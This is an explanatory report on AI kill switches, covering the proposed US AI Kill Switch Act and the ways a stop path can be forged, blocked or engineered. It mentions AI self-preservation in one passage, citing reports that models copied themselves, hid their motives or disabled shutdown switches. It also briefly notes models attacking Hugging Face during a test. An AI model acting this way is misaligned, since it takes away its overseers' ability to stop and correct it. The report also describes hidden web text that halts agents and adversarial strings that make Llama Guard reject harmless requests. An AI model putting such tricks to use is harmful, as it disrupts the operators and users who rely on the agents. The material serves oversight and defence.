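Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that OpenAI had disclosed that week that its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. The printed bill is dated 13 July, before that disclosure, so the attack probably drew attention to the bill rather than inspired it.

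US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing power. A company falls under it if it offers such a system to others through a hosted service or similar connection and earned at least $500 million from it, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to issue rules that require these companies to be able to do four things:

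- stop the model from running
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shut the system down.

Companies would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. Such incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, an AI hiding its actions from monitoring, and an AI pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Unintended conduct by the AI also counts if it kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.

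The bill describes a graded stop, from slowing the model or limiting its computing power, through disabling one capability, to suspension and full shutdown. Its measures also include moving dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists some of these among the abilities that companies would have to maintain, but the bill only tells the Secretary to *consider* requiring them. The Secretary could therefore require an off switch and leave customers to find their own backup.

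After a covered incident, the Secretary could order the company to take any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company would carry out the order itself, preserve the model and its operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, which federal inspectors would then check. According to Anadolu Agency, the government would get no direct access to the company's servers. This at least avoids creating one central switch that an attacker could take over.

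A company that thought the order was mistaken would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and a petition left unanswered by then would count as refused. A mistaken shutdown could therefore last a week before the company got its first answer. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill doesn't address whether the court could suspend the order while it considered the case, so the company could presumably ask it to.

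Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. The larger fine would be nearly 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earned the minimum $500 million a year from its model, but about 15% of the daily revenue of a company that earned $50 billion a year. The largest developers could afford to disobey for a while, although the government could also take them to court.

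The bill does not require companies to protect the shutdown mechanism against attackers. The Secretary would have to publish voluntary standards for shutting down AI systems, which could include security advice. Blocking a lawful shutdown would be a covered incident, but using an administrator's stolen password to shut down a healthy model would not fit any of the bill's definitions, so the company would not have to report it under this law.

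It also has no procedure for checking that an order is genuine. The June letter arrived late on a Friday and took effect immediately, and a forger would choose a similar time. A company facing a possible $20 million fine might obey before checking the order. Calling a known number at the department would take only minutes, but both sides would have to agree on the number beforehand and make sure someone answered it at night.

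Read literally, the bill's definitions leave out a model released this year because it earned nothing last year, so Fable 5 would have been exempt in June. The Secretary could fix this in the yearly updates to the definitions that the bill calls for. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, which is supposed to take place in a controlled environment. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test but reached a real company, so lawyers could dispute whether the exclusion applies.

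The Act would probably not have authorised the June order. Tricking a model into finding software flaws is misuse, which isn't a covered incident unless it fits one of the listed categories. The Act would not have prevented the order either, because the Commerce Department used separate powers. Developers would therefore have to prepare for stop orders from two departments under different rules.

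### The argument over who should hold the switch

Supporters of the bill argue that no current law guarantees that developers of the most powerful models can shut them down. In MacKenzie's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation endorses the bill as a commonsense safeguard. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network says that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will release them faster and win customers in riskier markets.

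Customers seem more willing to use an AI when they control the off switch. The staff at Yokkaichi let an AI run their column partly because they could always disconnect it. A switch that a government controls may make some buyers less willing. A hospital in Europe that lost Fable 5 overnight because of an American export order has a reason to prefer a model that the US government can't suspend. International Business Times UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze* reports that investors complained the suspension gave Chinese developers time to catch up.

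Another criticism is that the switch may not work on the systems that people fear most. Semafor notes that AI models could respond to the possibility of being switched off by copying themselves elsewhere, hiding their motives or disabling the switch. It says that researchers have caught models trying all three, though its short report doesn't describe the tests. Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. That is a fair criticism of this bill, which requires an off switch for the developer's own service but does little about copies on other people's machines. The switch would still help in the more ordinary case where a hosted model is causing harm and its developer is slow to act.

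Republican Senator John Kennedy's competing proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act, would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States but let the companies decide whether to use it. On 16 September 2026 he asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. Paul said such an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in programs that analyse prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea as a further delay.

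Paul's objection is strong against a requirement that covers all AI, and much weaker against the Lieu and Moran bill, whose cost and revenue limits exclude almost every medical program. But a prescription checker built on a large hosted model would still stop when that model did, so the hospital would need another way to check prescriptions whatever the law required of its own software.

Who holds the switch also affects which error is more likely. A company loses revenue when it stops its model, so it will tend to wait too long. An official loses nothing directly from a mistaken stop but could be blamed for a disaster, so they may order a stop too soon. Requiring both to agree would make a forged or hasty stop harder, but it would also delay a necessary one, as with any other 2oo2 vote.

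Two days after the Senate blocked Kennedy's request, Governor Gavin Newsom of California issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. On 12 November, Feldgoise and colleagues still grouped the order with the federal bills as proposals to require a kill switch. Kennedy can still try to pass his bill through the normal committee process.

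### Text that halts an agent

Text that an AI agent reads can also stop it. The underlying model receives web pages, emails and files in the same stream of text as its operator's instructions, and it can't reliably tell which parts have authority. If a certain phrase makes the agent stop, anyone who can get that phrase into a document the agent will open can stop it. Polish trains had the same weakness, since any transmitter that sent the right tones could stop them.

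Some of these phrases have legitimate uses. Anthropic's documentation for developers has included a test phrase that makes its models refuse to continue, so that customers can check how their software handles a refusal. Website owners may also want to turn away hostile agents. In 2025, Sechan Lee and Sangdon Park tested this by hiding text from human visitors in web pages, intending it to trigger the safety training of agents told to collect personal data or look for security holes. The text stopped the agents in more than 80% of attempts.

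That is useful for a website owner, but it only works if the safety training of the agent's model still works. A criminal could run a model without that training, or filter out the hidden text. Honest companies are less likely to do either, so a stop phrase may work better on their agents than on hostile ones. It is also a poor emergency stop for an agent that has gone wrong by itself, because the agent has to read and obey the order.

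An attacker can also make the classifiers that screen a model's requests reject harmless ones. In 2024, Qingzhao Zhang and colleagues generated harmless-looking pieces of text about 30 characters long. Adding one to ordinary users' requests made Llama Guard 3, a safety filter from Meta, reject more than 97% of them. In their scenario, the attacker first had to get the text into the users' requests, for example by tampering with the software that sends them. This is much easier when the target is an agent that reads the open web, because it takes in text written by strangers.

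Suppose an agent reads 200 documents a day, and one document in 1,000 contains text that makes it stop. It will stop at least once on about 18% of days. The calculation is the same whether an attacker planted the text or an innocent document triggered the filter, so the operator can't tell from the rate alone whether anyone is attacking.

Stricter filters make this attack easier. Anthropic says it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and that it made this safety margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The wider margin is meant to make it harder for attackers to get dangerous help, and it does, but it also means that text doesn't have to look very dangerous to cause a block. A company that uses an agent to examine suspicious software would be particularly exposed, because the software's author decides what the agent reads. If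 the agent stops and the company's system moves on to the next file, the attacker's software avoids inspection.

When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. A forged block is therefore much less useful to an attacker, since the customer still gets an answer, though from a somewhat weaker model. Similarly, the agent that examines software could pass a blocked file to another model or a person and treat the block itself as suspicious.

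The direct fix is to prevent the text an agent reads from stopping it. The program that runs the agent can accept stop orders over a separate, authenticated channel and halt the agent regardless of how the model responds. Text in a document could then at most raise an alarm. Classifiers would still have to read untrusted text, so an attacker could trigger them.

### What a stopped data centre loses

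Stopping a model that is answering customers destroys little of its work, because each request takes seconds or minutes and the model itself stays in storage. Customers lose more, particularly if an agent stops halfway through a job and leaves, say, half of a company's records in an old database and half in a new one. The developer also loses revenue, which for a model that earned $500 million a year would be about $25 million over 18 days if no customers switched to the developer's other models.

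Training is different, because one calculation runs across thousands of chips for weeks. If the chips stop, the run loses everything since the last *checkpoint*, a saved copy of its state. Frequent checkpoints reduce that loss, but saving takes time. John Young worked out the best compromise in 1974. If a save takes C minutes, the run saves after every T minutes of work, and interruptions come every M minutes on average, then

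Share of time lost ≈ C/T + T/(2M)

The first part is time spent on saving. The second is repeated work, because a random interruption destroys half an interval on average. The total is smallest when the two parts are equal, which gives the square-root rule:

Best interval T = √(2CM)

Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, so a realistic value for M is about 186 minutes. Assuming each save takes one minute, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes.

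| Minutes between saves | Time spent saving | Work repeated | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 1.3% | 21% |
| 10 | 10% | 2.7% | 13% |
| 19 | 5.2% | 5.2% | 10% |
| 60 | 1.7% | 16% | 18% |

An emergency stop at a random moment would then destroy about ten minutes of work, or about $5,300 at the rent of $2 per chip per hour assumed earlier. Keeping the same chips idle for a day would cost about $790,000, or 150 times as much. The lost work is therefore a weak reason to hesitate over a stop, provided the operator can restart soon afterwards. With a few minutes' warning, the operator could save the work first and lose almost nothing.

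The square-root rule assumes that interruptions come at random, but an attacker can choose when to force a stop. If someone forced a stop 15 minutes after every restart, a run that saved every 19 minutes would never reach its next checkpoint and would make no progress. Saving every ten minutes would let it keep ten minutes of work from each attempt. The operator could also wait for several unexplained stops in a row before saving more often, which would avoid the extra overhead in normal times.

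### When a data centre leaves the grid

Large data centres use as much electricity as cities, and the grid has to match supply and demand from moment to moment. If a large user suddenly stops drawing power, the power stations briefly produce too much. The grid's frequency and the local voltage rise, and if they rise too far, other equipment disconnects to avoid damage.

On 10 July 2024, a protective device failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. The line's automatic equipment repeatedly tried to restore power, causing six short voltage dips in 82 seconds. According to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand then dropped off the grid almost simultaneously. Many data centres had controls that counted the dips and switched to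 backup power after three within a minute. Staff had to reconnect them by hand. The grid's frequency rose only slightly, from its normal 60 hertz to 60.047, but operators had to act to lower the local voltage.

There was no large-scale power outage, and nobody had tried to stop the data centres. The protective response was sensible at each site, but it caused trouble because about 60 sites responded at once. An order to shut down a widely used model could have a similar effect if the model ran at several sites in the same region. If one site drawing 1,000 megawatts stopped within a second, demand would fall by two thirds as much as it did in Virginia. If the site instead reduced its demand by 100 megawatts a minute, it would take ten minutes to stop, and the grid would have time to adjust.

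Virginia also shows why cutting the grid supply is a poor way to stop an AI. When a data centre switches to its own generators, the grid loses the demand but the computers keep running. Colgan and colleagues found that on-site backup power had kept data centres running in two recent events that cut their grid connection. An official who ordered a utility to disconnect a rogue AI could disturb the power supply of everyone nearby while the AI kept running. Someone would also have to shut down the generators and batteries, which belong to the data centre's operator, and an operator willing to do that could shut down the computers directly.

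A sudden stop could also be an attacker's aim. Someone who could forge shutdown orders to several large data centres could disrupt the grid by suddenly removing demand, much as someone with a manufacturer's access to solar inverters could by removing supply. The AI Kill Switch Act addresses this risk only in part. It tells the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on what companies must be able to do. The clause on emergency orders doesn't repeat this, and it requires consultation only with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, not with grid operators.

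## Design measures that protect a kill path, and what they cost

Most ways of protecting a kill path involve a trade-off. A stop command that is harder to forge tends to be slower or easier to block, and a milder stop may not end the hazard. For example, a data centre that reduces its demand over ten minutes is easier on the grid than one that stops within a second, but it leaves a harmful AI running for ten more minutes.

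### A local button with its own wires

The simplest well-protected stop is a button wired directly to the contactor that supplies a machine's power. A constant current through the wires holds the contactor closed. Pressing the button breaks the circuit, and the contactor opens. A cut wire has the same effect, so an attacker can't block the stop by cutting the cable. The circuit also has no computer for anyone to attack over a network.

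To block a hardwired emergency stop, someone has to come to the site and bridge the wires or jam the contactor. Triggering it is much easier, because anyone within reach can press the button. A cover prevents accidental presses, but a lock would keep people from using the button in an emergency. Corroded wiring can also stop the machine when there is no danger.

The emergency stop button has to stay independent of any remote stop. If both send their signals through one computer, an intruder in that computer can block both. Remote restart is another weakness. Trend Micro tested cranes that attackers could switch back on by radio after the operator had stopped them. A latch that keeps the power off until someone resets it at the machine prevents this. With a latch, every false stop at an unstaffed pumping station two hours from the nearest engineer lasts at least two hours. That delay is worth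 accepting wherever people work near the machine.

### Authenticated remote orders

A shared key and a counter keep outsiders from forging a remote stop order or replaying an old one, but they don't prevent an attacker from intercepting a genuine order and delivering it late. *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (2026) analyses this problem for control signals sent to equipment through smart meters, and counts a delay of 15 minutes as a successful attack. Its conclusions rest on theory and limited laboratory tests. It suggests that the sender could tolerate less delay each time it repeats an order, so an attacker gains little by interfering with the retries.

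Time limits on stop orders work only if the sender's and receiver's clocks agree. If an order expires after 30 seconds and the receiver's clock is 40 seconds fast, the receiver rejects every genuine order. A lost key has the same result, and nobody may notice either fault for months because stop orders are rare. The sender can detect both by sending a harmless authenticated test message every few minutes and raising an alarm if the receiver doesn't confirm it. A spare key in a safe also helps if the first is lost, although someone could steal the spare.

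If every machine in a fleet holds the same secret key, someone who takes one machine apart can forge orders to all of them. With digital signatures, each machine holds only a public key, which lets it check orders but not create them. The secret key stays at the owner's office, where it needs much better protection than a single machine would get.

### Several people for the largest orders

Authentication can't stop an insider with a valid key. The owner can require several people to approve large orders, for instance by splitting the signing key so that any two of three holders can sign together but none can sign alone. An attacker then needs two holders to force an order and two to block one. As with sensors, these two numbers add up to N+1, where N is the number of holders.

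The table assumes that a thief has a 1% chance a year of getting any one holder's key. It also assumes that each holder answers a call within ten minutes 90% of the time by day and 50% of the time at night.

| Approvals needed, out of three | Order sent within ten minutes, day | Order sent within ten minutes, night | Thief gets enough keys, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.9% | 87.5% | 3% |
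| Two | 97.2% | 50% | 0.03% |
| Three | 72.9% | 12.5% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two approvals makes a successful theft about 100 times less likely, but half of the orders at night would go out late. Both figures are optimistic if the holders aren't independent, because one convincing fake emergency could fool two of them and one phone outage could make all three unreachable.

Requiring two people to approve an order makes sense when the order can wait or would do great damage if misused, such as halting a whole fleet. One person should be enough to stop one machine. Restarting a machine or bypassing a trip can also require two people, because delaying those actions never blocks a stop.

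### Limits and random delays on mass stops

An owner can also limit how many machines one account may stop in an hour. The limit has to be in a separate gateway or in the machines themselves, because otherwise an intruder who took over the account could remove it. The limit slows a genuine mass stop too. At 200 cars an hour, stopping a fleet of 4,000 robotaxis takes 20 hours, so the owner might let a second key holder lift the limit.

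Making each device wait a random time before it obeys a stop command spreads the stops over time. *Delay Makes a Difference* (2013), by Temple, Chen and Tippenhauer, applies this to electricity meters with a remote off switch. An attacker who controls many meters could black out homes, or switch the meters off and on in a pattern that disturbs the grid's frequency. With random delays, total demand can't change abruptly, and the utility may have time to detect the attack and stop it. In the study, delays drawn from a geometric distribution greatly reduced the size of an attack with little effect on the utility's daily operations.

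With a geometric delay, a meter that has received an order makes a random draw at regular intervals and disconnects only when the draw succeeds. If the chance of success is p each minute, the average wait is 1/p minutes, and after t minutes

Share of meters disconnected = 1 − (1 − p)^t

Suppose an attacker orders 4 million meters to disconnect, each in a home using 1 kilowatt (both numbers are invented). Without a delay, the grid loses 4,000 megawatts of demand at once.

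| Time since the order | Demand lost, two-hour average delay | Demand lost, 12-hour average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 33 MW | 6 MW |
| 10 minutes | 320 MW | 55 MW |
| 30 minutes | 890 MW | 160 MW |
| 2 hours | 2,500 MW | 610 MW |

If the utility cancels the order after 30 minutes, the two-hour delay limits the outage to about 890,000 homes. At the 200,000 reconnections a day assumed earlier, those homes lose about 2 million days of supply in total, compared with 40 million if all 4 million homes lose power. The delay makes little difference to a supplier collecting debts.

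The meter itself must impose the delay, because an attacker who controls the central computer could turn off a delay imposed there. The meter must also ignore repeats of a pending order. If every repeat started its own countdown, an attacker could send the order 100 times, and more than half of the meters with a two-hour delay would disconnect in the first minute. Changes to the meter's keys also need a delay, or the attacker could lock the utility out before it cancelled the order.

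Long delays don't suit urgent stops. For example, after a power station fails, a grid operator may have to cut off some customers quickly to keep the rest of the grid stable. In *On Optimization of Command-Delaying for Advanced Command Authentication in Smart Grid Systems*, Mashima, Rajendran and colleagues study a much shorter delay for such orders. Equipment at the substation holds an order while a computer simulates its effect on the grid, and blocks the order if the simulation shows a problem. This can work even when attackers have taken over the control centre and can send authenticated orders, as happened in Ukraine in 2015.

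The delay in such systems is typically around a tenth of a second, which is too short for a thorough check. Simulating a grid model with 2,007 nodes took more than nine seconds. Simulating a shorter period with the model reduced to 447 nodes took 0.58 seconds, but the result was less accurate.

Delaying every order could itself make the grid unstable, so Mashima and colleagues choose which ones to delay. They give each customer load a weight, such as its size, and look for the choice that maximises

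Security score = sum of (weight × delay) over the loads to be cut in each planned-for failure

on condition that the grid stays stable in all those failures. With 100 loads there are 2^100 possible choices, far too many to simulate. Their shortcut starts by delaying every load. When a simulated failure makes the grid unstable, it removes the delay from the least important load involved and tries again. An attacker can still cut off the loads without a delay immediately, but these tend to be the smaller ones.

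### Graded stops

A graded stop starts with a measure that causes little disruption and moves to a more drastic one only if needed. At an AI-run plant, the operator might first narrow the range in which the AI can move the valves, then hand over to the fallback controller, and trip the plant only as a last resort.

This makes a sensitive trigger affordable. In the earlier example, the AI monitor's nine false alarms a year would cost about $540,000 instead of $9 million if each caused a $10,000 handover and one in 20 still led to a $1 million trip.

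If the crew needs two minutes to see whether each step has worked, three steps take six minutes, which is too slow for a hazard that develops in five. The automatic trip therefore has to act when its limit is reached, whichever step the crew has reached.

An attacker can also exploit the milder steps. A warehouse robot that runs at half speed for weeks looks like a maintenance problem, so a forged slowdown may last much longer than a forged stop. Staff may put off the expensive step too long. The owner can set a deadline for each step, after which the next one follows automatically unless someone confirms that the danger has passed. This prevents stalling but will sometimes trigger a step unnecessarily.

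### A simple controller behind the AI

In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha published an influential account of the Simplex architecture, a way to build a fallback controller. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a University of Illinois lecture based on Sha's slides, explains that the architecture pairs a simple, highly reliable controller with a complex one that performs better but is less reliable. A safety check determines which one is in control. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, writes that the design keeps the safety of the simple algorithm while gaining the features of the complex one.

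The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still recover. Engineers calculate in advance the range of conditions from which it can return the plant to safety, and the check removes the AI before the plant leaves that range. In the earlier example, the plant trips when a tank is 90% full, and a fault raises the level by two percentage points a minute. A simple controller that can stop the rise within one minute has to take over by 88%. A crew that needs eight minutes has to take over by 74%, which is below the AI's preferred level of 80%. If the worst possible fault raised the level by six points a minute, the simple controller would have to take over by 84%.

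Sha also argued for spending effort on a simple core instead of on several complex controllers. He assumed that software's failure rate is proportional to its complexity and inversely proportional to the effort spent on it. Suppose one team with the whole budget builds a controller that has a 10% chance of failing during some period. If three teams split the budget, each version has a 27% chance of failing, and a majority vote among the three fails 18% of the time even if they fail independently. A core with a tenth of the complexity, built with half the budget, has a 2% chance of failing. According to Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a presentation of Sha's paper, the conclusion is that a simple, reliable core matters more than the degree of diversity among versions.

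The assumption about effort is crude, but a small program is also easier to check for security flaws. The safety check is the main new target, because an attacker who can falsify its sensor readings can force a handover or prevent one. If the check could also return control to the AI automatically, the attacker could switch control back and forth until the process became unstable. Requiring a person to return control prevents this, though the plant runs less efficiently until they do.

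Government advice now favours such fallbacks. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers AI in industrial control systems. It recommends failsafes that return control to conventional automation or to people, and thresholds for doing so. It also advises plant owners to specify in their contracts when AI features can be disabled, and to keep the power to disable them. It warns that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants, which would rule out using one as the safety check.

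### One-way links and separate networks

A one-way link has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a detector at the other, with no path back. A plant can use one to send readings to an outside monitoring company without letting the company send anything in. CISA similarly advises owners to push data out of the plant's network instead of giving AI systems lasting access to it.

The receiver on a one-way outward link can't ask for a lost message again, so the plant has to send important data more than once. Suppliers can't repair anything remotely, so a technician has to travel. An AI hosted elsewhere couldn't control the valves over this link, and nobody could use it to disconnect the AI. An owner who wants a remote disconnect can add a second one-way link, leading inwards to a receiver that recognises only the disconnect order.

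A separate safety network would have closed the route that the Triton intruders took. Full separation means buying extra sensors, cables and workstations. Engineers have to carry software updates to the safety system by hand, and an infected laptop or memory stick can still introduce malware. The updates may also arrive later, leaving known flaws unpatched for longer.

### Testing, and the stops it causes

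Tests reveal stops that a fault or an attacker has blocked, but a technician who disconnects the wrong wire can shut the plant down. The best test interval balances these two risks. Take a single safety channel with D dangerous undetected failures a year and T years between tests. A hazard arises H times a year and causes a loss L if the stop fails. Each test has a probability q of causing a false stop, which costs C. Then

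Yearly cost = H × (DT/2) × L + qC/T

Best interval T = √(2qC/(HDL))

This is the same kind of square-root rule as the one for checkpoints in AI training. The table uses the earlier figures of one failure in 50 years, one hazard in ten years, a $100 million accident and a $1 million stop, and assumes that one test in 200 trips the plant.

| Time between tests | Expected accident losses a year | False stops from testing, cost a year | Total |
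|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $100,000 | $5,000 | $105,000 |
| 12 weeks | $23,000 | $22,000 | $45,000 |
| One month | $8,000 | $60,000 | $68,000 |
| One week | $2,000 | $260,000 | $262,000 |

The best interval between tests is about 12 weeks. It would fall to about eight weeks if intruders also disabled the channel once every 50 years on average and the tests revealed it. The calculation leaves out deaths and the cost of technicians' time.

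A test against sabotage has to cover the whole path from sensor to valve, because an intruder who has altered the safety controller can also falsify its health report. Closing a shutdown valve completely would stop the plant, so technicians often move it only part of the way. Partial movement shows that the valve isn't stuck, but not that it would close tightly. Technicians may also bypass a trip during a test, and an attacker who knows the schedule can attack then. In a 2oo3 system, testing one sensor at a time keeps the other two in service.

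Drills test the people in the kill path. An unannounced call at 3 a.m. to whoever can order a remote disconnect reveals outdated phone numbers and long waits like those on Waymo's hotline. Completing the drill with a real handover to the fallback controller would cost $10,000 in the earlier example but also show whether that controller still works.

### A chemical unit with three ways to stop

Suppose a company builds a distillation unit in which an AI moves the valves, as at Yokkaichi. A full stop costs $1 million and a handover to the fallback controller costs $10,000. The company installs three kill paths:

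- **Local buttons:** one at the unit and one in the control room cut the power that holds the shutdown valves open, and springs close the valves. The wires don't pass through any computer.
- **Automatic trip:** a separate safety controller cuts the same power when two of three pressure sensors exceed the limit. Its programming key stays in a locked cabinet.
- **Remote AI disconnect:** a signed order from head office or the AI's supplier moves a selector switch from the AI to the fallback controller. The crew can also turn the switch by hand, and only they can turn it back.

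The company has to decide what happens when the remote link fails. If outages of more than ten minutes occur 20 times a year, a handover each time would cost $200,000. Because the crew can disconnect the AI themselves, the company decides that a lost link will only raise an alarm. At an unstaffed unit, the jamming dilemma would be harder to avoid, and stopping when the link is lost would probably be the better choice.

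| Attacker | Local buttons | Automatic trip | Remote AI disconnect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts or jams the outside link | Neither | Neither | Block |
| Steals a disconnect key | Neither | Neither | Force |
| Controls one pressure sensor | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Controls the AI and the ordinary control system | Neither | Force | Block |
| Controls the safety controller | Neither | Force or block | Neither |
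| Has physical access to all the equipment | Force or block | Force or block | Force or block |
| **Cost of one stop** | **$1 million** | **$1 million** | **$10,000** |

An intruder in the ordinary control system can force a trip by driving the pressure up to the limit. If the fallback controller runs in the same system, the intruder can sabotage it too. The crew could still turn the selector switch, but the intruder would still control the process, leaving only the $1 million stops. Running the fallback on separate hardware with its own network removes this weakness for the price of another controller.

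The buttons are the hardest to block, but the crew has to know when to press them, so the unit also needs a mechanical pressure gauge. The buttons and the automatic trip use the same shutdown valves, so both fail if those valves stick. This is a reason to fit two valves in series and keep a mechanical relief valve.

False stops would cost this unit about $165,000 a year. Handovers triggered by nine false alarms a year from an AI monitor would account for $90,000 of that. Accidental button presses, at one every 20 years, would cost an average of $50,000 a year. Four tests a year, each with a one-in-200 chance of tripping the plant, would add $20,000, and random faults in the two-out-of-three (2oo3) trip would add about $5,000. Staffing one control-room post around the clock would cost $600,000 a year. A company that wanted the AI so it could run without a crew would therefore pay far more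 to keep this kill path ready than it would for false stops.

### What the rules require

Since its 2016 edition, IEC 61511 has required a security risk assessment of the safety instrumented system. The assessment must cover deliberate attacks, and the design must withstand the identified risks, but owners still have to decide how much protection is enough.

The IEC 62443 series, on the security of industrial control systems, gives more detail. It requires owners to divide a plant into zones with controlled connections between them, and to separate safety equipment from the rest or treat the whole shared zone as safety-related. It doesn't require an emergency stop, but it prohibits security controls that interfere with essential functions such as emergency stops. For example, a receiver that locked itself after five wrong keys would let an attacker easily block a disconnection by sending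 wrong keys. Both standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes them binding.

The guidance from CISA and its partners is also voluntary. It recommends that operators' safety procedures and incident plans include ways to bypass or replace the AI. Its general advice on access control would help protect a bypass, but it has no specific advice on preventing someone from forging or blocking the handover.

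Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system can interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Article 15 requires the system to resist outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. That requirement is broad enough to cover a forged stop, but Article 15 doesn't mention the stop function, and a selector switch or fallback controller outside the AI system may not count as part of the system.

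Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

These rules might not apply to the distillation unit at all. The Act's list of high-risk uses in infrastructure covers AI safety components in electricity, gas, heating and water supply, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure, but not in chemical manufacturing. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* adds that AI that only optimises performance is not automatically a safety component if its failure poses no risk to health or safety. The company could argue that its AI only saves steam and that the independent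 trip handles the danger.

The same amendment exempted machinery from meeting most of the AI Act's high-risk rules directly. Cooley reports that the European Commission must instead add the relevant requirements to the EU Machinery Regulation. Until it does, that regulation's own health and safety requirements apply in full, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. The consultancy IBF Solutions says the regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027.

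The Machinery Regulation comes closest to requiring a protected stop. Most machines must have an emergency stop that works in every operating mode, and control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazardous situation. Blocking a needed stop would clearly create one. Forging a stop on a machine that is safe at rest usually causes only financial loss, so a manufacturer could probably comply without preventing forged stops. For wireless controls, a lost connection must not create a hazard, but whether it should trigger a stop depends on the machine.

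Montana lawmakers removed a requirement that operators be able to disable the AI from the bill that became the state's 2025 law on AI-controlled infrastructure, as MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* confirms. Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) originally required operators to be able to disable the AI and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time", to test a policy that included a fallback, and to consider what disruption a full shutdown might cause. An amendment requested by the bill's sponsor, Daniel Zolnikov, replaced "shutdown capabilities" in its title with "a risk management policy".

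Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), as enacted, requires only a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, and the operator doesn't have to write the policy until after deploying the AI. Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) lists "ISO/IEC 4200" among the frameworks, presumably a misprint for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI systems. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) records that the governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025, but its description of the bill still mentions "requiring shutdowns".

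An operator in Montana could therefore comply without having any way to disconnect its AI. Even the original bill would not have required operators to protect the disconnect mechanism from attackers, and neither would the proposed federal AI Kill Switch Act.
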